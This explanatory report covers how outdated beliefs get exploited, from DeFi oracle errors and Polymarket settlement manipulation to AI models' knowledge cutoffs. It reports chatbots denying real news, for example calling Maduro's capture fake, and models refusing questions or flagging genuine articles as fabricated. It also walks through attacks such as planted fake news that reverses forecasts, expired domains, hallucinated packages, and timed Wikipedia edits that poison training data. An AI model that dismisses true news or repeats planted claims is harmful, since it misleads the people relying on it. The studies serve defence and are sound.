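An error of 2.85% would be harmless to most borrowers. Those affected had used a special mode that allows much larger loans when the collateral and the borrowed asset normally move together, as wstETH and ether do. According to LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026), an analysis by another of Aave's risk advisers, the first liquidations came in the same block of transactions as the faulty update, and there were 47 within about two minutes. All of these loans had been safe one block earlier. Correcting the price took another four hours.

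### Did borrowers lose $26.9 million?

The liquidations transferred about 10,938 wstETH, worth $26.9 million at the oracle's mistaken price. The borrowers lost far less than that, but two reports treat the size of the liquidated positions as the loss. Noda writes in *One Stale Timestamp, $26 Million Gone* that 34 users "lost roughly $26.9 million", and The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) describes the accounts as losing a combined $26 million.

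LlamaRisk calculates that liquidators took about $27.6 million of the borrowers' wstETH and repaid about $26.6 million of their debt. It puts the borrowers' loss at $1.03 million, or a little under $4 for every $100 repaid. About $761,000 of this was extra collateral that the liquidators received because the price was too low. The other $267,000 was the standard 1% liquidation bonus, on loans that should not have been eligible for liquidation.

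An independent calculation gives nearly the same answer. In *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement*, TokenLogic (2026) counted 382.76 ether lost to the wrong price and 129.72 in bonuses, a total of about 512 ether, or $1.06 million at that morning's price. TokenLogic proposed that Aave refund the borrowers in full. Aave recovered money from several parties that had profited, leaving its treasury to cover about 317 ether.

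Nobody seems to have caused the error on purpose, and the liquidators were using the program as its designers intended. The two risk firms disagree about where the fault lay. In a follow-up to its *Post-Mortem*, Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for operating the oracle but described the failure as a rare mismatch between its software and the contract. LlamaRisk's reply to the *Post-Mortem* blamed the software, because the contract's 3% limit was known and fixed. LlamaRisk was also asking for the power to approve such updates, so it stood to gain from the argument. Still, it is hard to dispute its point that a trial run on a copy of the blockchain would have exposed the problem. The error occurred in the software's first live update, about two hours after Aave's governance had authorised it.

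### When traders know the moment of reading

Traders can also exploit a fresh price if they know exactly when a system will read it. They can move the price just before the reading and let it return afterwards, much as someone might edit a web page just before a dataset's builders copy it.

Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, which pay out on the same terms as its 15-minute ones, gave traders a chance to manipulate the outcome every five minutes, day and night. Until August 2026, an oracle took one price at the start and one at the end. Someone who held "up" when Bitcoin was slightly below its opening price could buy Bitcoin on a large exchange in the last few seconds and perhaps raise the price enough for the contract to pay a dollar instead of nothing.

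In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu looked for these pushes on Binance. They compared 100 days in 2025, before Polymarket offered any of the short contracts they studied, with the first 56 days of the five-minute contract, from 12 February to 8 April 2026. The second period had 16,073 five-minute cycles with trading on Polymarket.

The researchers measured the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in each ten-second interval of a cycle. After the launch, the imbalance in the final ten seconds rose by about 50% relative to the rest of the cycle. The rise was about 3.9 times as large in the 6% of cycles where the contract was still close to even odds, when a small push is most likely to change the result. About a quarter of the final price move in those cycles reversed within the next ten seconds. Traders reacting to real news would have had no reason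 to wait for the end of a cycle, and their price moves would probably have lasted.

A market as small as Polymarket's could influence Bitcoin's price because a manipulator only has to move the price slightly, for a few seconds. In the median cycle, traders exchanged about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket, compared with $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance, and Bitcoin ended only 6.6 basis points from where it started.

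Dai, Jia and Yu then labelled a cycle "manipulated" if its final imbalance was at least 16 times its typical level. They chose this threshold to capture the top tenth, or 1,613 cycles. These cycles were more common at weekends and during the Asian and overnight hours, when trading is thin and the same sum moves the price further. When the market gave one side at least a 90% chance with ten seconds left, the other side normally won 1% of the time, but it won 34% of the time when a large push favoured it.

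This last comparison can't prove manipulation by itself, since any large purchase makes "up" more likely to win, whatever the motive. The researchers considered whether the purchases were hedges by Polymarket's market makers, who might buy Bitcoin to offset the "up" contracts they had sold. They rejected this explanation because a market maker has almost nothing to hedge when a contract is nearly certain to pay or expire worthless, and would normally build a hedge during the cycle instead of all at the end.

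The estimated gains are large for such a short period. The researchers identified 821 likely manipulators among about 243,000 Polymarket trading accounts, or wallets. These 821 wallets made $8.2 million in the manipulated cycles, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and market makers lost $0.6 million. In all other cycles combined, the same wallets roughly broke even.

These gains are less certain than the trading pattern. The study counted a wallet as a manipulator if it traded in at least five manipulated cycles and made at least $2,000 in them, so the group was certain to show a profit in those cycles. Lucky traders would meet the same test and then break even elsewhere. The study doesn't match the Polymarket wallets to Binance accounts, so it can't show that the people who profited were the ones pushing the price. The $8.2 million also leaves out trading fees and anything the manipulators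 lost on their Bitcoin trades.

Stronger evidence comes from contracts that were harder to manipulate. Polymarket's 15-minute contracts used the same oracle but gave Bitcoin more time to move well away from its opening price, so a late push was less likely to decide the result. When those contracts settled, the imbalance on Binance rose by only about 7%, and the price didn't reverse afterwards. Late pushes also stopped changing the results of the five-minute contracts after Polymarket switched to settling them on a 60-second average in August 2026.

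## What determines how much an outdated belief can cost?

The harm an outdated belief can do depends on how much the world can change before the holder updates it, and on how many of the people dealing with the holder already know about the change. Financial economists have formulas for both, because dealers need them to set prices.

### A standing quote is a free option

A call option is the right to buy something at a fixed price until a fixed date, and a put option is the matching right to sell. Both normally cost money. If a share trades at $100, the right to buy it at $100 tomorrow is worth something today, because the holder profits if the price rises and doesn't have to buy if it falls.

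A dealer who offers to sell a share at $100 gives other traders a free option to buy it at that price. Until the dealer changes the quote, they can wait and buy only if the share becomes worth more than $100. *Information Effects on the Bid-Ask Spread* (Copeland and Galai, 1983) therefore treats the dealer's bid as a put option and the ask as a call option, both given to traders who know more. In the paper's model, the dealer needs a wider spread to cover the cost of these options when the price is more variable.

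A customer-service agent that keeps offering last month's price until someone updates its instructions also gives customers a financial option, which its owner has probably never tried to value.

### The square-root rule for prices

Suppose a share costs S and has an annual volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly return) of σ. After a delay of T years, the standard deviation of the price change is about S × σ × √T. It grows with the square root of the delay because random moves partly cancel over time.

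About half the time the price has fallen, nobody accepts the dealer's offer to sell, and the dealer loses nothing. In the other half the price has risen, and for a bell-shaped distribution the average rise is about 0.8 standard deviations. Half of 0.8 is 0.4, so for each share on offer:

expected loss ≈ 0.4 × S × σ × √T

*Estimating ATM Option Prices* (Gundersen, 2023) derives the same result from Black–Scholes, the standard option-pricing formula, by setting the interest rate to zero and approximating a curve near its centre with a straight line.

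For a $100 share with 30% annual volatility, the expected loss is about half a cent after one second, 4 cents after one minute and 75 cents after one trading day, counting only the hours when the US stock market is open. A trading day is 23,400 times as long as a second, but the loss is only about 150 times as large.

The rule assumes that the offer is made at the current price, that the price moves continuously with steady volatility and no trend, and that the other party decides whether to accept at the end of the delay. The dealer will lose less than the rule gives if traders compete to take a quote as soon as it is slightly wrong.

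A margin also reduces the loss. If the dealer asks $100.10 instead of $100, the price has to rise by 10 cents before the offer is worth taking. The typical move in one second is only about 1.2 cents, so the margin removes nearly all the loss. Over a day the typical move is $1.89, so 10 cents makes little difference.

The rule gives the loss per quote, and a dealer who updates every minute issues 390 quotes in a trading day. Someone who exploited all of them would make about $15 a share, compared with 75 cents if the dealer quoted once a day. Faster updates therefore reduce the total loss only if a margin, a fee or a trading limit stops people from exploiting each small error.

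*A Multi-Venue Solana/DeFi Microstructure Data Corpus* (2026) compares about 164,000 blockchain oracle prices for three cryptocurrencies with prices on a large exchange. The older an oracle price was, the further it tended to be from the exchange price. The median oracle price was 2 seconds old, and about a fifth were at least 5 seconds old.

### Facts that change in jumps

A returns policy stays the same for months and then changes in one step, as does the ownership of a web domain. Volatility means little for such facts, and a simpler formula works better:

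expected loss ≈ rate of change × delay × loss per change

Suppose that 2% of the domains on an agent's list of approved suppliers change hands each year, and the list is six months old. The chance that a given domain has a new owner is about 1%. If a new owner would exploit any order sent to it, and each exploited order costs $5,000, the expected loss is about $50 per order.

This formula treats changes as a Poisson process, meaning independent events that arrive at a steady average rate. According to *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025), this is the most standard assumption about web pages in research on search-engine crawlers. The formula is accurate when a change is unlikely but overstates the risk over long delays. For a policy that changes twice a year on average, it gives a 100% chance of a change within six months, while the actual probability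 under a Poisson process is 63%.

Muhle-Karbe and Nutz (2010), in *Small-Time Asymptotics of Option Prices and First Absolute Moments*, proved that over very short delays, the loss grows with the square root of the delay if the price has any continuous random movement, even if it also jumps. The loss grows in direct proportion to the delay only if the random movement comes entirely from jumps that add up to a finite total distance.

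So the square-root rule suits shares, currencies and cryptocurrencies, while the jump formula suits policies, permissions, ownership and most shop prices. Checking sooner removes a larger share of the expected loss when the jump formula applies. Cutting the delay by 99% removes 99% of the expected loss from a policy change but only 90% of the expected loss from a moving share price.

Neither formula works for a change that someone has scheduled or can cause. If a shop has announced a price rise for 1 March, a February price list will be accurate until that day, but an average rate of change doesn't show when the list will become wrong. In the ticket case at the start of this report, the seller controls the change, so the relevant figure is the full loss per change rather than that loss multiplied by a small probability.

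### Why average accuracy understates the exposure

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 honest requests, and 1% of them depend on a stale belief. The agent gives 10 bad answers, so a test on ordinary traffic would show 99% accuracy. If 50 attackers also watch for changes and each send one request while the agent's belief is stale, the agent gives 60 bad answers to 1,050 requests, or 5.7%.

Attackers account for an even larger share of the losses. If each stale price is $10 too high or too low, the 10 honest customers' gains and losses roughly cancel, while the 50 attackers cost the agent's owner $500.

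Making an agent's beliefs more current on average may not help much. If the owner cuts the number of honest requests affected by outdated beliefs from 10 to 5, but attackers still find 50 opportunities, the agent gives 55 bad answers instead of 60. The number of bad answers given to attackers falls only when the owner makes the gaps too short or too small to exploit.

*Bid Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) showed that adverse selection alone is enough to create a spread, even for a dealer with no running costs and no profit. Recovering the $500 in the example above would take 50 cents from each of the 1,000 honest customers.

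The same pattern appears in automated market makers, blockchain programs that hold a pool of two assets and set a price from the amounts in the pool. In most of them, the price changes only when someone trades, so it goes out of date whenever the wider market moves. *Active Liquidity On Chain* (Solmaz, Heimbach and Milionis, 2026) compared a year of such trades with prices on a large exchange. For the main pair of assets on the Solana blockchain, the pool gained an average of 5.34 basis points per trade when measured against the market price five seconds before the trade, but lost 0.22 basis points when measured against the price two seconds after it.

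Only 9% of these pools' trading, by value, came when the market price was barely moving. The figure was 32% for a newer kind of pool, whose operator keeps updating the price without waiting for a trade, and these newer pools were ahead by 0.37 basis points after two seconds. Frequent updates explain only part of the difference, because some operators also charge certain customers more and fill trades at worse prices than they advertise. Still, the difference is good evidence that stale and fresh prices attract different mixes of customers.

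### How often is it worth checking?

Checking constantly would remove most of these losses, but each check costs money or time. Ling and Mi (2004), in *An Optimal Trade-off between Content Freshness and Refresh Cost*, solved the problem for a stored copy of a page that changes at random times. When the cost of a missed change grows steadily with its age, the best interval between checks is:

√(2 × cost of a check ÷ (rate of change × cost per day of missing a change))

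Suppose a policy changes once every 100 days on average, each day a change goes unnoticed costs $20, and a check costs 10 cents. The best interval between checks is one day. Checks then cost 10 cents a day, and staleness costs another 10 cents a day on average. If the policy changed four times as often, the best interval would be half a day.

This calculation assumes that nobody times their requests. If an attacker can take everything of value within an hour of a change, checking daily is little better than checking weekly. The owner may have to check several times an hour to reduce the loss much, or else accept it.

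An attacker can also exploit how a defender allocates a limited number of checks. *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020) notes that the best schedule for a crawler often ignores pages that change too frequently, since a fresh copy would soon be outdated. That schedule suits a search engine that wants as many fresh pages as possible, but an agent that spends money and follows it could have permanently outdated beliefs about the facts that change fastest.

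*Imperfect Market-Monitoring and SOES Trading* (Foucault, Röell and Sandås, 1999) explicitly models the adversary in a Nasdaq system that automatically carried out small orders at dealers' posted prices. Professional day traders, whom the dealers called "bandits", used the system to profit from quotes that dealers had been slow to update.

In the model, dealers and day traders each choose how closely to monitor the news. Each one's chance of seeing news first is their monitoring level divided by the combined level of everyone, and the cost of monitoring rises with the square of the level. If a dealer and four day traders all monitor at level 1, the dealer is first 20% of the time. If the dealer moves to level 2, this rises to 33% and the dealer's cost quadruples. At level 4, the dealer is first half the time, for 16 times the original cost. Each dealer stops adding monitoring when a little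 more would cost as much as it saves, so no dealer monitors continuously and day traders always find some stale quotes.

In this model, as in Ling and Mi's formula, monitoring rises with the square root of the amount at stake. If four times as much money is at risk, it is worth checking about twice as often. Solmaz and colleagues found a similar pattern in one of the newer blockchain pools, whose operator updated prices more often when the market was more volatile.

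Dealers can also infer from each other's quote changes that there is news, but so can the day traders, who then look for dealers that haven't reacted. When one dealer monitors more closely, this can therefore protect the other dealers or expose them, depending on whether they or the traders react faster.

The data only partly supported the model. Foucault and colleagues found more day trading in volatile stocks, as they had predicted. But they did not find wider spreads in stocks with more day trading, contrary to both their model and the dealers' complaints. They published a revised version of the paper in 2003 as *Market Making with Costly Monitoring*.

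### What automated market makers lose between updates

Automated market makers give the clearest formula for how losses depend on both delay and fees. Economists measure the loss against a portfolio that makes the same trades as the pool but at current market prices, a benchmark that *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (2022) introduced. In the most common design, the amounts of the two assets in the pool, multiplied together, stay constant as people trade. If trading is free and traders can act at any moment, the expected loss per day is:

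σ² ÷ 8 × value of the pool

Here σ is the daily volatility. At 5% a day, a $1 million pool loses about $312 a day.

On a real blockchain, traders can act only when the network adds a new block of transactions. But without a fee, the time between blocks makes almost no difference to the daily loss. Longer gaps produce larger errors, so traders take more from the pool each time, but they get fewer chances to do so.

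A fee changes this, because the price has to be wrong by more than the fee before anyone can profit. Milionis, Moallemi and Roughgarden (2023), in *Automated Market Making and Arbitrage Profits in the Presence of Fees*, found that the loss then shrinks to roughly the share of blocks in which a profitable trade exists. To get the new loss, multiply the old one by:

1 ÷ (1 + fee × √(2 ÷ average days between blocks) ÷ σ)

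For the same pool with a fee of 0.3%, the formula gives:

| Average time between blocks | Share of blocks with a profitable trade | Loss per day on $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 0.9% | $3 |
| 12 seconds | 12% | $38 |
| 2 minutes | 31% | $95 |
| 10 minutes | 50% | $155 |

With a fee in place, faster updates reduce the loss. When the fee is large compared with the typical price move between blocks, the loss grows with the square root of the time between blocks and the cube of the volatility. If volatility doubled to 10% a day, the 12-second pool would lose about $272 a day instead of $38, so a few volatile days can account for much of a year's losses.

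The formula assumes that blocks arrive at random. *Loss-Versus-Rebalancing under Deterministic and Generalized block-times* (Nezlobin and Tassy, 2025) showed that when price moves between blocks are small compared with the fee, evenly spaced blocks give the smallest loss, up to about a sixth less than random ones. This is because long gaps add more loss than short gaps save.

Some pools take their price from an oracle instead. *Oracle-Parametrized Constant Function Market Makers* (2026) divides their losses into a running cost between updates and the value that traders extract when the new price arrives. For these pools, the timing of updates matters as well as their number.

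### Where the formulas fail for AI agents

These models all compare a stale price with the current market price, but many of an agent's beliefs have no price. An agent might let a former employee into a building because its staff list is old, or send medical records to a domain that now belongs to someone else. The jump formula still applies in principle, but someone has to guess the loss per change, and a rare disaster could dominate the average. A dealer can also see a trading loss by the end of the day, while an agent's owner might never learn that the records went to the wrong place.

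The models also rest on the assumption that attackers want a profit. In a trade, the attacker gains what the defender loses, so a fee larger than the gain makes the attack pointless. But someone who wants to cause damage may pay a $5 fee to trigger a $10,000 mistake. Milionis and colleagues also assume that traders take any profit immediately because a rival would otherwise get it. An attacker with no rivals who has found a stale belief can wait until exploiting it is worth more.

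An outdated belief can cause greater losses when many copies of an agent hold it. Thousands of copies may share one model or document store, and exploiting one copy doesn't correct the rest. Losses from an outdated market price are more limited, because a stock quote covers a fixed number of shares and each trade that exploits an automated market maker's outdated price moves it closer to the correct one.

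If 10,000 agents each hold a particular stale belief 1% of the time and their errors are independent, about 100 agents are wrong at any moment, and the number will almost never reach 150. If they all read the same store, all 10,000 are wrong 1% of the time and none are wrong the rest of the time. The average is the same, but when the store is stale, 100 times as many agents are wrong at once. An attacker who finds the gap can use it 10,000 times, which could justify far more effort than attacking a single agent would.

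## How can attackers use what a model does not know after its knowledge cutoff?

An attacker can use a model's published cutoff to work out which events the model missed in training. But some of what the model learned was already outdated by the cutoff.

### Why a model has no single cutoff

A web crawl from 2023 contains many years-old copies of Wikipedia articles, some from as far back as 2016. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date that best matches a model's knowledge of a particular source. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well several open models predicted the text of each version. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month whose versions it predicts best.

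For three models trained on a dataset called the Pile, the best month was March 2020, when the Pile's builders copied Wikipedia. The RedPajama model's best month was in mid-2019, even though its training data included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its data were older versions, most of which came from web crawls. Developers use software to remove duplicates, but it misses copies that differ slightly, for instance in spacing or citation numbers. The Pile's builders counteracted this by including their fresh copy of Wikipedia three times and using relatively little other web data.

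By contrast, the models' knowledge of *New York Times* articles ended about when their developers stopped collecting web pages. A newspaper article usually has one version, while a Wikipedia page may have hundreds. A stated cutoff is therefore a fair guide to whether a model was trained on reports of an event, but a poor one to whether it knows the latest version of a fact that people keep revising, such as a tax rule.

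Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, tested newer models with 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025. They looked for dates after which a model's answers suddenly got worse:

| Model | Stated cutoff | Dates when answers got worse | Questions refused after the last date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
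| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |

Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 out of 2 almost two years before its stated cutoff, and then to 0.05. Part of the first drop may have occurred because the model began refusing more questions, not because it lacked the knowledge to answer them. Of these four models, GPT-OSS-120B is probably the easiest to exploit, because it kept answering most questions about events it had not learned about.

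Asking a model for its cutoff doesn't help much, because the answer can be wrong. Grok 4 gave a date a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, two years before its measured cutoff. A model's knowledge of recurring facts also doesn't all end in the same year. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), which covers 18 such facts, small open models with a cutoff around 2023 answered some with current information and others with real but older information.

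A model can also learn about a change and still give the old answer. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, which changed the official address of most places in the country. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models and found at least 20 that knew about the reform. When asked a plain question about an old address, 14 of those 20 named the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Adding a date to the question made some of them answer correctly every time.

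Many developers put today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. When Phan and Nguyen did this for 12 models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, 10 still gave only the old province for 68 to 100% of addresses. With reasoning on, putting the date in the question itself eliminated these answers for seven of eight models. These follow-up tests used only 80 addresses and one run each, but they suggest that attackers can also exploit changes from before the cutoff, particularly recent ones. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, likewise found that models did worse on recent reversals of medical advice than on long-settled ones.

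### Denying events that happened

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, the magazine *WIRED* asked the free versions of several chatbots about it that morning. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a search service advertised as giving real-time answers, suggested that the user had seen misinformation.

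*WIRED* blamed the knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. The *Columbia Journalism Review* article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disputes this. CJR's researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so it is more plausible that the system had not searched the first time. Perplexity told *WIRED* that its software had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which can lead the service to use less computing power on an answer.

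In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. The model had no internet connection and had been trained on data up to 2024. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, its replies accused Karpathy of trickery for claiming that the year was 2025, and accepted the date only after the model could look things up.

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) measured how often models reject real news by showing four models one news passage at a time and asking whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the fabricated passages, but also 46% of the genuine ones. The rate for genuine news ranged from 20% for GLM-5.3 Flash to 68% for Claude Sonnet 5. If 10 articles in 1,000 were fake, a filter with the average rates would remove nearly all 10, along with about 450 real articles.

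When an agent rejects true news because it conflicts with its training, someone who would have lost money if the agent had believed the news can profit without doing anything. Suppose a supplier lost its safety licence last month and a customer emails the buying agent to warn it. The agent learned in training that the supplier was licensed, so it treats the warning as a scam and places the order. An agent that checked the licence register would avoid this mistake. None of these tests involved an attacker.

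### Accepting events that never happened

The opposite error is to accept an invented event that an attacker has dated after the model's cutoff.

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) used 3,629 questions about real events to test whether models repeat false answers more often when the events happened after their knowledge cutoff. It gave models a short news-style passage that supported a false answer, but told them that the passage might be wrong and that they should give the answer they believed. GPT-5.1 repeated the false answer for 43% of questions about events before its cutoff and 92% of those about events after it. For o4-mini, the figures were 34% and 81%. Three other models already repeated about 80% of the false answers about events before their cutoffs, so their rates had less room to rise.

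The older and newer questions were about different events, so some of the difference in results may come from the topics. But GPT-5.1's results on the newer events are hard to explain unless it was mostly repeating whatever it had just read. It gave the right answer 87% of the time when the passage was true and the planted answer 92% of the time when the passage was false.

Zhang and Stadie tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, against an attacker who knows only what question a forecasting system will answer. The attacker publishes one fake news article and hopes the system finds it. When the researchers gave the models the article directly, it reversed 82% of the stock forecasts that had pointed the other way, and 74% of those on prediction-market questions. Running the stock forecasts again without the article reversed 17% of them by chance. A genuine article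 in its place changed the decision on stocks 22% of the time, while the fake one changed it 64% of the time.

Models questioned whether the event was real in only about 6% of their written reasons for the single-search forecasts. Yet models from the same group had flagged almost every fake when asked directly. Whether a model is too suspicious or too trusting about recent news seems to depend largely on what it is instructed to do.

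The fake article also has to reach the model. Simple systems that retrieve only a few passages found it in 2 to 15% of runs. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from their published descriptions. These systems run many searches per question and found the article about 90% of the time. On political questions, the two systems reversed 63% and 74% of opposing forecasts, compared with 31% for a simple system. On stock questions, the difference was much smaller, and one of the two did no worse than the simple system. The tests used a fixed archive of news, so an article on the live web might be harder or easier to find.

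Telling a model to be careful only partly protects it. In Lai and Huang's tests on recent events, a warning about misleading passages lowered o4-mini's rate of false answers from 82% to 75%. A prompt to check whether the passage was trustworthy, and to answer from it if so, raised the rate to 96%. The same prompt made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more cautious, but the model also declined to answer many questions when the passage was true. A model has no memory of events after its cutoff to compare a passage with, though it can still check whether the passage is coherent.

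Checking the publisher works better, as long as the attacker can't forge the name. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), five fake articles reversed 74% of the forecasts they could have reversed. A list of approved publishers reduced this to 14% when the articles came from an obscure outlet, but it was 77% when they carried a forged name from the list.

### Names that changed hands

A model may have learned, correctly, that a web domain belongs to a reputable company. If the company later stops paying for the domain, anyone can register it. The address looks the same, so an agent that relies on what the model learned will send the new owner whatever it would have sent the old one. Software packages and cloud storage addresses can carry the same risk when a service lets someone else take a name its owner has given up.

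Criminals exploited expired domains long before AI agents existed. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) cites cases in which attackers bought the expired domains of defunct banks, or expired domains from which other websites still loaded code. A new owner can also receive email sent to the old owner's addresses, which may include password resets.

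The same study gives a rough idea of how quickly domains lapse. The researchers checked published lists of images for training AI systems. In August 2022, 0.7% of the images on a list from 2021 were on expired domains, compared with 3.7% for a list from 2015 and 6.5% for one from 2010, or roughly half a percent a year. This understates how many domains changed hands, because the researchers didn't count expired domains that somebody had already bought and put back online. The lists are also full of photo sites, which may lapse more or less often than the business sites an agent would deal with.

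No published study seems to have measured how often AI models recommend expired domains or abandoned storage addresses. The closest research is about package names that models invent. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) collected 199,840 coding answers from five models and checked the packages they named against the main public registries for Python and JavaScript. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were of packages that did not exist when the model named them. An attacker can register such a name and wait for a developer or agent to install the package.

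An invented package name was never valid, so this attack doesn't depend on the model being out of date. However, at least 23 of the names had belonged to malicious packages that the registries had since removed. These cases still differ from a safe package that changed hands, because the packages were dangerous when they existed.

Attackers don't seem to be rushing to register the invented names. About 1% were registered as packages within six months, and the rate was no higher for names on a list that Churilov accidentally left public. One name turned out to host malware after the tests.

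Invented and abandoned package names need different checks. Looking up whether a package exists will catch an invented name only until an attacker registers it. That lookup will never catch a trusted name under new ownership, because the name has existed all along, so the agent would have to check whether the owner has changed since the model's training.

### Libraries with known flaws

Programmers build most software from libraries, packages of code that other people maintain. When someone discovers a security flaw in a library, its maintainers usually release a corrected version and publish a warning. A model trained on older code may still use the flawed version.

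Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 Python programming tasks from the question site Stack Overflow and asked them to state which version of each library to use. Among the tasks for which a model named a version, 37 to 56% included at least one version listed in the public catalogue of security flaws. Between 63 and 75% of those flawed versions were rated high or critical in severity. One model chose version 41.0.3 of a popular encryption library, which installs without any warning although the catalogue lists seven flaws in it.

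Between 72 and 91% of these flaws were already public before the models' cutoffs. The models typically chose versions 9 to 31 months older than their cutoffs, probably because the web contains far more code written for established versions than for new ones. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in Wikipedia text. Retraining a model more often would therefore help less than its new cutoff date suggests.

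The remaining 9 to 28% became public too late for the model to have learned about them, but an attacker can read the warnings and look for software that still uses the old versions. All ten models also tended to choose the same few risky versions, so an attacker could use a handful of test questions to learn which flaws are likely to appear in much new software.

These figures measure exposure rather than break-ins. A flaw in a library is harmless if the program never uses the affected part, and many companies scan their code for known flaws before releasing it. The models also had to answer from memory, whereas a coding agent can look up the current version.

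Wang and colleagues found that telling models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them suitable version numbers from an outside source greatly reduced the number of flaws. If an agent leaves the version out, the installer normally fetches the newest release. This avoids old flaws but exposes the user to any malicious release that nobody has noticed yet, so some developers impose a waiting period on new packages.

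### Planting errors in future training data

Attackers can also exploit the delay between when a dataset's builders choose a web page and when someone copies it. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated two ways to do this.

One attack uses expired domains. Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and sharing the images would be expensive and might infringe copyright. Each developer who uses the list downloads the images again, perhaps years after the list's builders looked at them. Someone who buys an expired domain on the list can replace the images there, and every later download will include the replacements.

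Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, by spending $60 a year on expired domains that had hosted some of them. Earlier research had found that share, about 40,000 images, large enough to corrupt a model. When Carlini and colleagues altered 1,000 images in a private copy of the dataset and trained a model on it, the model misidentified the picture they had targeted 60% of the time. They also bought some of the expired domains and recorded who requested the missing images. During the study, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have corrupted.

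The second attack targets Wikipedia. Anyone can edit an article, but volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. Developers normally train models on complete copies of Wikipedia rather than the live site. Wikipedia makes these copies on a schedule, twice a month for the English edition. The copying takes nearly a day and goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Carlini and colleagues found that they could predict to the minute when it would reach a given article. An edit made just before then enters the copy and stays there even after volunteers correct the live page.

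The traders who pushed Bitcoin's price just before Polymarket's oracle read it relied on the same kind of predictability. But a wrong settlement price affects one contract, while an error in a copy of Wikipedia can enter many models and remain in each for as long as people use that model.

The researchers warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they had studied. Their main recommended defence was to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Six adopted this defence, but three large datasets released after the paper's first version still lacked it.

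Hash checks also reject images that have changed harmlessly. By August 2022, about 183 million of the images in LAION-400M no longer matched the originals, often because the site's owner had changed or removed them. A strict check would have discarded nearly half the dataset. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in a random order, or holding back recent edits until volunteers had time to review them.

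Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used the first attack and found none. The only suspicious domain they identified belonged to a reseller showing advertisements. But they searched only two datasets, and the last copy they checked was from 2022.

### When does search help?

Search corrects many of these errors, as ChatGPT's second answer about Maduro showed. But chatbots don't search for every question, because searching costs money and slows the answer. Software decides when to search, and CJR notes that the companies don't disclose how. If a question's wording affects that decision, as Perplexity's explanation suggests, an attacker might be able to phrase a request so that the system answers from memory.

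Systems are most likely to skip the search when nothing in the question suggests that the answer has changed. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. The level equaled a limit the European Union had set in February 2024. The model cited older, less protective American standards without warning that they might be out of date. Unlike a question about Maduro's capture, which mentions the news, the question about lead contained no sign that the rules had changed.

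An agent's owner can avoid relying on the model's judgement by requiring a lookup for certain kinds of fact, such as prices, software versions, legal limits and who owns an account or domain. This would have caught the old encryption library, which the model had no apparent reason to doubt.

The agent's choice of source also matters. An open web search can correct an outdated belief, but it can also return the fake article that Zhang and Stadie's attacker published. Many facts have a more direct source that an outsider can't easily edit. A package registry lists the current release of a library, and a domain's registration record can show that somebody bought the domain after the model's cutoff.

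## What happens when search or memory returns something that used to be true?

An agent that looks up a fact depends on every system that relayed it. Suppose a wholesaler ends free returns on 1 March. A purchasing agent will keep planning around free returns until it receives the new policy, which first passes through several systems that each keep their own copy.

### How a changed fact reaches an agent

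The wholesaler first has to publish the change. A search engine's crawler then has to revisit the page and copy it, and the search engine has to add the new copy to its index, the database it searches. To save work, websites and search services also keep caches, temporary copies that they reuse for a set time. When the agent searches, a ranking program orders the matching pages. The agent may then save what it reads in its memory and use the note weeks later without searching again.

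The change can get stuck at any of these steps, by accident or because someone wants it to:

| Step | Ordinary cause of delay | How someone could lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The company updates its main page but forgets an old PDF | A seller leaves the old terms online on purpose |
| Crawling | The crawler returns only every few days or weeks | The site blocks crawlers from the new page |
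| Indexing | The search engine treats the new page as a duplicate of the old one | Someone publishes many near-copies of the old page |
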